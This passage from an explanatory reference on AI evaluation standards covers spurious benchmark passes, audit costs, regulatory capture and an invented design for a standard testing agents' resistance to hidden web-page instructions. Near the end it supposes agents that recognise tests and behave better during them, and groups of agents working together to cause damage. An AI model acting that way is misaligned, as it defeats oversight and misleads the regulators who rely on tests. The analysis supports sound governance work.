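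Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the benchmark happens to contain the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word. It might then give bomb instructions to a child who asked without saying "help". Adding questions to the benchmark would not necessarily fix this, because the toy could rely on some other accidental pattern.

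This is a strong objection to treating a pass as a guarantee, but benchmarks can still provide useful evidence without a causal theory. Suppose testers take a random sample of 3,000 real conversations with the toy and find no dangerous answers. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such conversations contains one. This estimate holds only while the toy's software and the way children use it stay the same, and it does not cover attackers who choose their words deliberately. Testers therefore need new samples regularly, which is an argument for revising tests more often.

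A test can become outdated even when people understand the causes of what it measures. Engineers understood very well how speed and air resistance affect a car's fuel use, yet Europe's emissions test still came to differ greatly from real driving.

Stanovsky and colleagues would instead regulate AI by use. Where a failure could be very serious, as in medical devices or border control, a person would have to oversee the system's decisions and be accountable for them. Elsewhere, products would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes. This would protect people from hazards that no benchmark covers, but only if the overseers pay attention. The researchers worry that overseers will approve whatever the system suggests. Regulators would need a way to test for that, and the test could also go out of date.

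### Capture, churn and private lawmaking

Faster revision gives more power to whoever writes the revisions. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that companies that sell AI also help design and promote the tests for it. Calling these tests "standards" suggests that independent experts agreed on them through a formal process, which is often untrue. They argue that decisions about safety, privacy and fairness then move away from elected governments and experts in those subjects.

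Their criticism creates a difficulty for every proposal here, because the consultation and consensus that slow a private standard down also make it legitimate. The government approval that Brundage and colleagues propose would help if officials had the time and expertise to examine what they approve. Brundage and colleagues also note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, and they want research on ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the companies being audited.

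Frequent revision is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that even the most basic audit they recommend would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A company that needed a complete new audit every quarter would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year, which a large developer could afford more easily than a small one. Constant changes make it hard to compare this year's systems with last year's. Replacing only the tests that have stopped working would limit both problems.

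### One design over two years

The following design is an illustration devised for this reference, with invented figures. It imagines a standard that tests whether AI agents ignore hidden instructions in web pages and documents. To pass, an agent must resist at least 95% of 200 known attacks. Four rules keep the standard current:

- Expiry: each edition lapses after 18 months. Developers may still sell their agents, but they lose the legal presumption that the agents are safe and must justify their own tests.
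- Saturation trigger: if at least 90% of agents pass in any quarter, a laboratory has one month to try new, unpublished attacks on ten certified agents. If the share they resist is at least ten percentage points lower than before, the standards body must propose a revision within three months.
- Default adoption: a revision takes effect two months after the standards body submits it, unless the regulator rejects it within one month. A revision that loosens a requirement needs the regulator's explicit approval.
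- Systems already certified: developers have six months to pass the new edition. After that, existing customers may keep an older agent, but the developer may not sell it to new customers as certified. A major change to an agent's model, tools or permissions ends its certificate immediately.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The first edition takes effect, with an expiry date of June 30, 2028 |
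| March 31, 2027 | 22 of 40 agents have passed in the first quarter |
| June 30, 2027 | 28 of 40 have passed in the second |
| September 30, 2027 | 37 of 40, or 92.5%, have passed in the third, which sets off the trigger |
| October 31, 2027 | The laboratory reports that ten certified agents resisted 97% of the old attacks but only 71% of the new ones |
| January 31, 2028 | The standards body submits a second edition with new attacks |
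| March 1, 2028 | The regulator's deadline passes without an objection |
| April 1, 2028 | The second edition takes effect and replaces the first |
| September 30, 2028 | Agents that have passed only the first edition lose their certified status for new sales |
| December 31, 2028 | The second edition has nine months left before it expires |

The laboratory's check matters because a high pass rate can reflect real improvements in safety. If the ten agents had also resisted about 97% of the new attacks, that would have suggested that developers had made them safer, and the test would not have needed replacing yet.

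Even this schedule is slow for AI. The second edition takes effect 15 months after the first. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, that length will have grown about 13-fold by then. If the pass rate stays the same, another 74 agents pass the old test in the six months after the trigger. The regulator could stop issuing certificates on October 31, when the laboratory reports the problem, but then no new agent could be certified for five months.

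The rule for older systems could fail because there are too few laboratories. By April 2028, 161 agents have passed the first edition. If laboratories can still test only 40 agents a quarter, they can retest at most 80 by the deadline, and only by turning away every new product. The other 81 would lose their status whether or not they were safe. Regulators would then face pressure to extend the deadline, as the European Commission did over plug-in hybrids. Laboratories could reduce the backlog by running only the new attacks, and they could start with the agents that have the most users or the widest permissions.

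Developers could also manipulate the trigger. If they had submitted two deliberately weak agents in the third quarter of 2027, the pass rate would have been 88% (37 of 42), which would not have set off the trigger. Random checks with new attacks, regardless of the pass rate, would make this harder, but they would not help if agents recognised the tests and behaved better during them.

The trigger also cannot detect a hazard that the test does not measure. If groups of agents began to cause damage by working together, the pass rate for hidden instructions might not change. The expiry date guards against this only if the standards body has to look for new hazards before it renews an edition. Reports from agents in everyday use could prompt an earlier revision, as fuel meters revealed the gap for plug-in hybrids.

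Default adoption could let a weak revision take effect, because one month may not be long enough for a regulator to notice it. ASTM's noise exemption for toys, adopted without a ballot, shows that a standards body could describe a looser requirement as a technical correction. In the United States, Congress would probably have to authorise default adoption, as it did for toys and infant products.

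### Forcing devices in the published proposals

Several of the AI proposals discussed here contain parts of the design, but none combines all four rules, and none would make a revised standard binding if the regulator did nothing.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "live certification", in which each certificate would list the conditions behind it, such as the model version and safety settings. The certificate would lose its status automatically after a material change or a set period. This would deal with systems that change after certification, but nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. The proposal also sets no expiry date for the audit standard itself, so an unchanged system could keep renewing its certificate under an outdated test.

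San Joaquin and colleagues include saturation among the reasons to retire a benchmark, and their sample notices have effective dates. No particular score triggers the process, so someone must still decide to begin it. Paskov and colleagues suggest updates every twelve months, but only as an example.

AIUC-1 already uses a version of one such device, requiring certified companies to meet its benchmarks in quarterly tests. But the certificate is private, and a company can give it up if the tests become too demanding. Trout and colleagues also describe proposals for governments to license private organisations that would set standards and check AI products against them. A government could revoke the licence of an organisation whose standard had gone out of date, but it would first have to notice the problem and decide to act.
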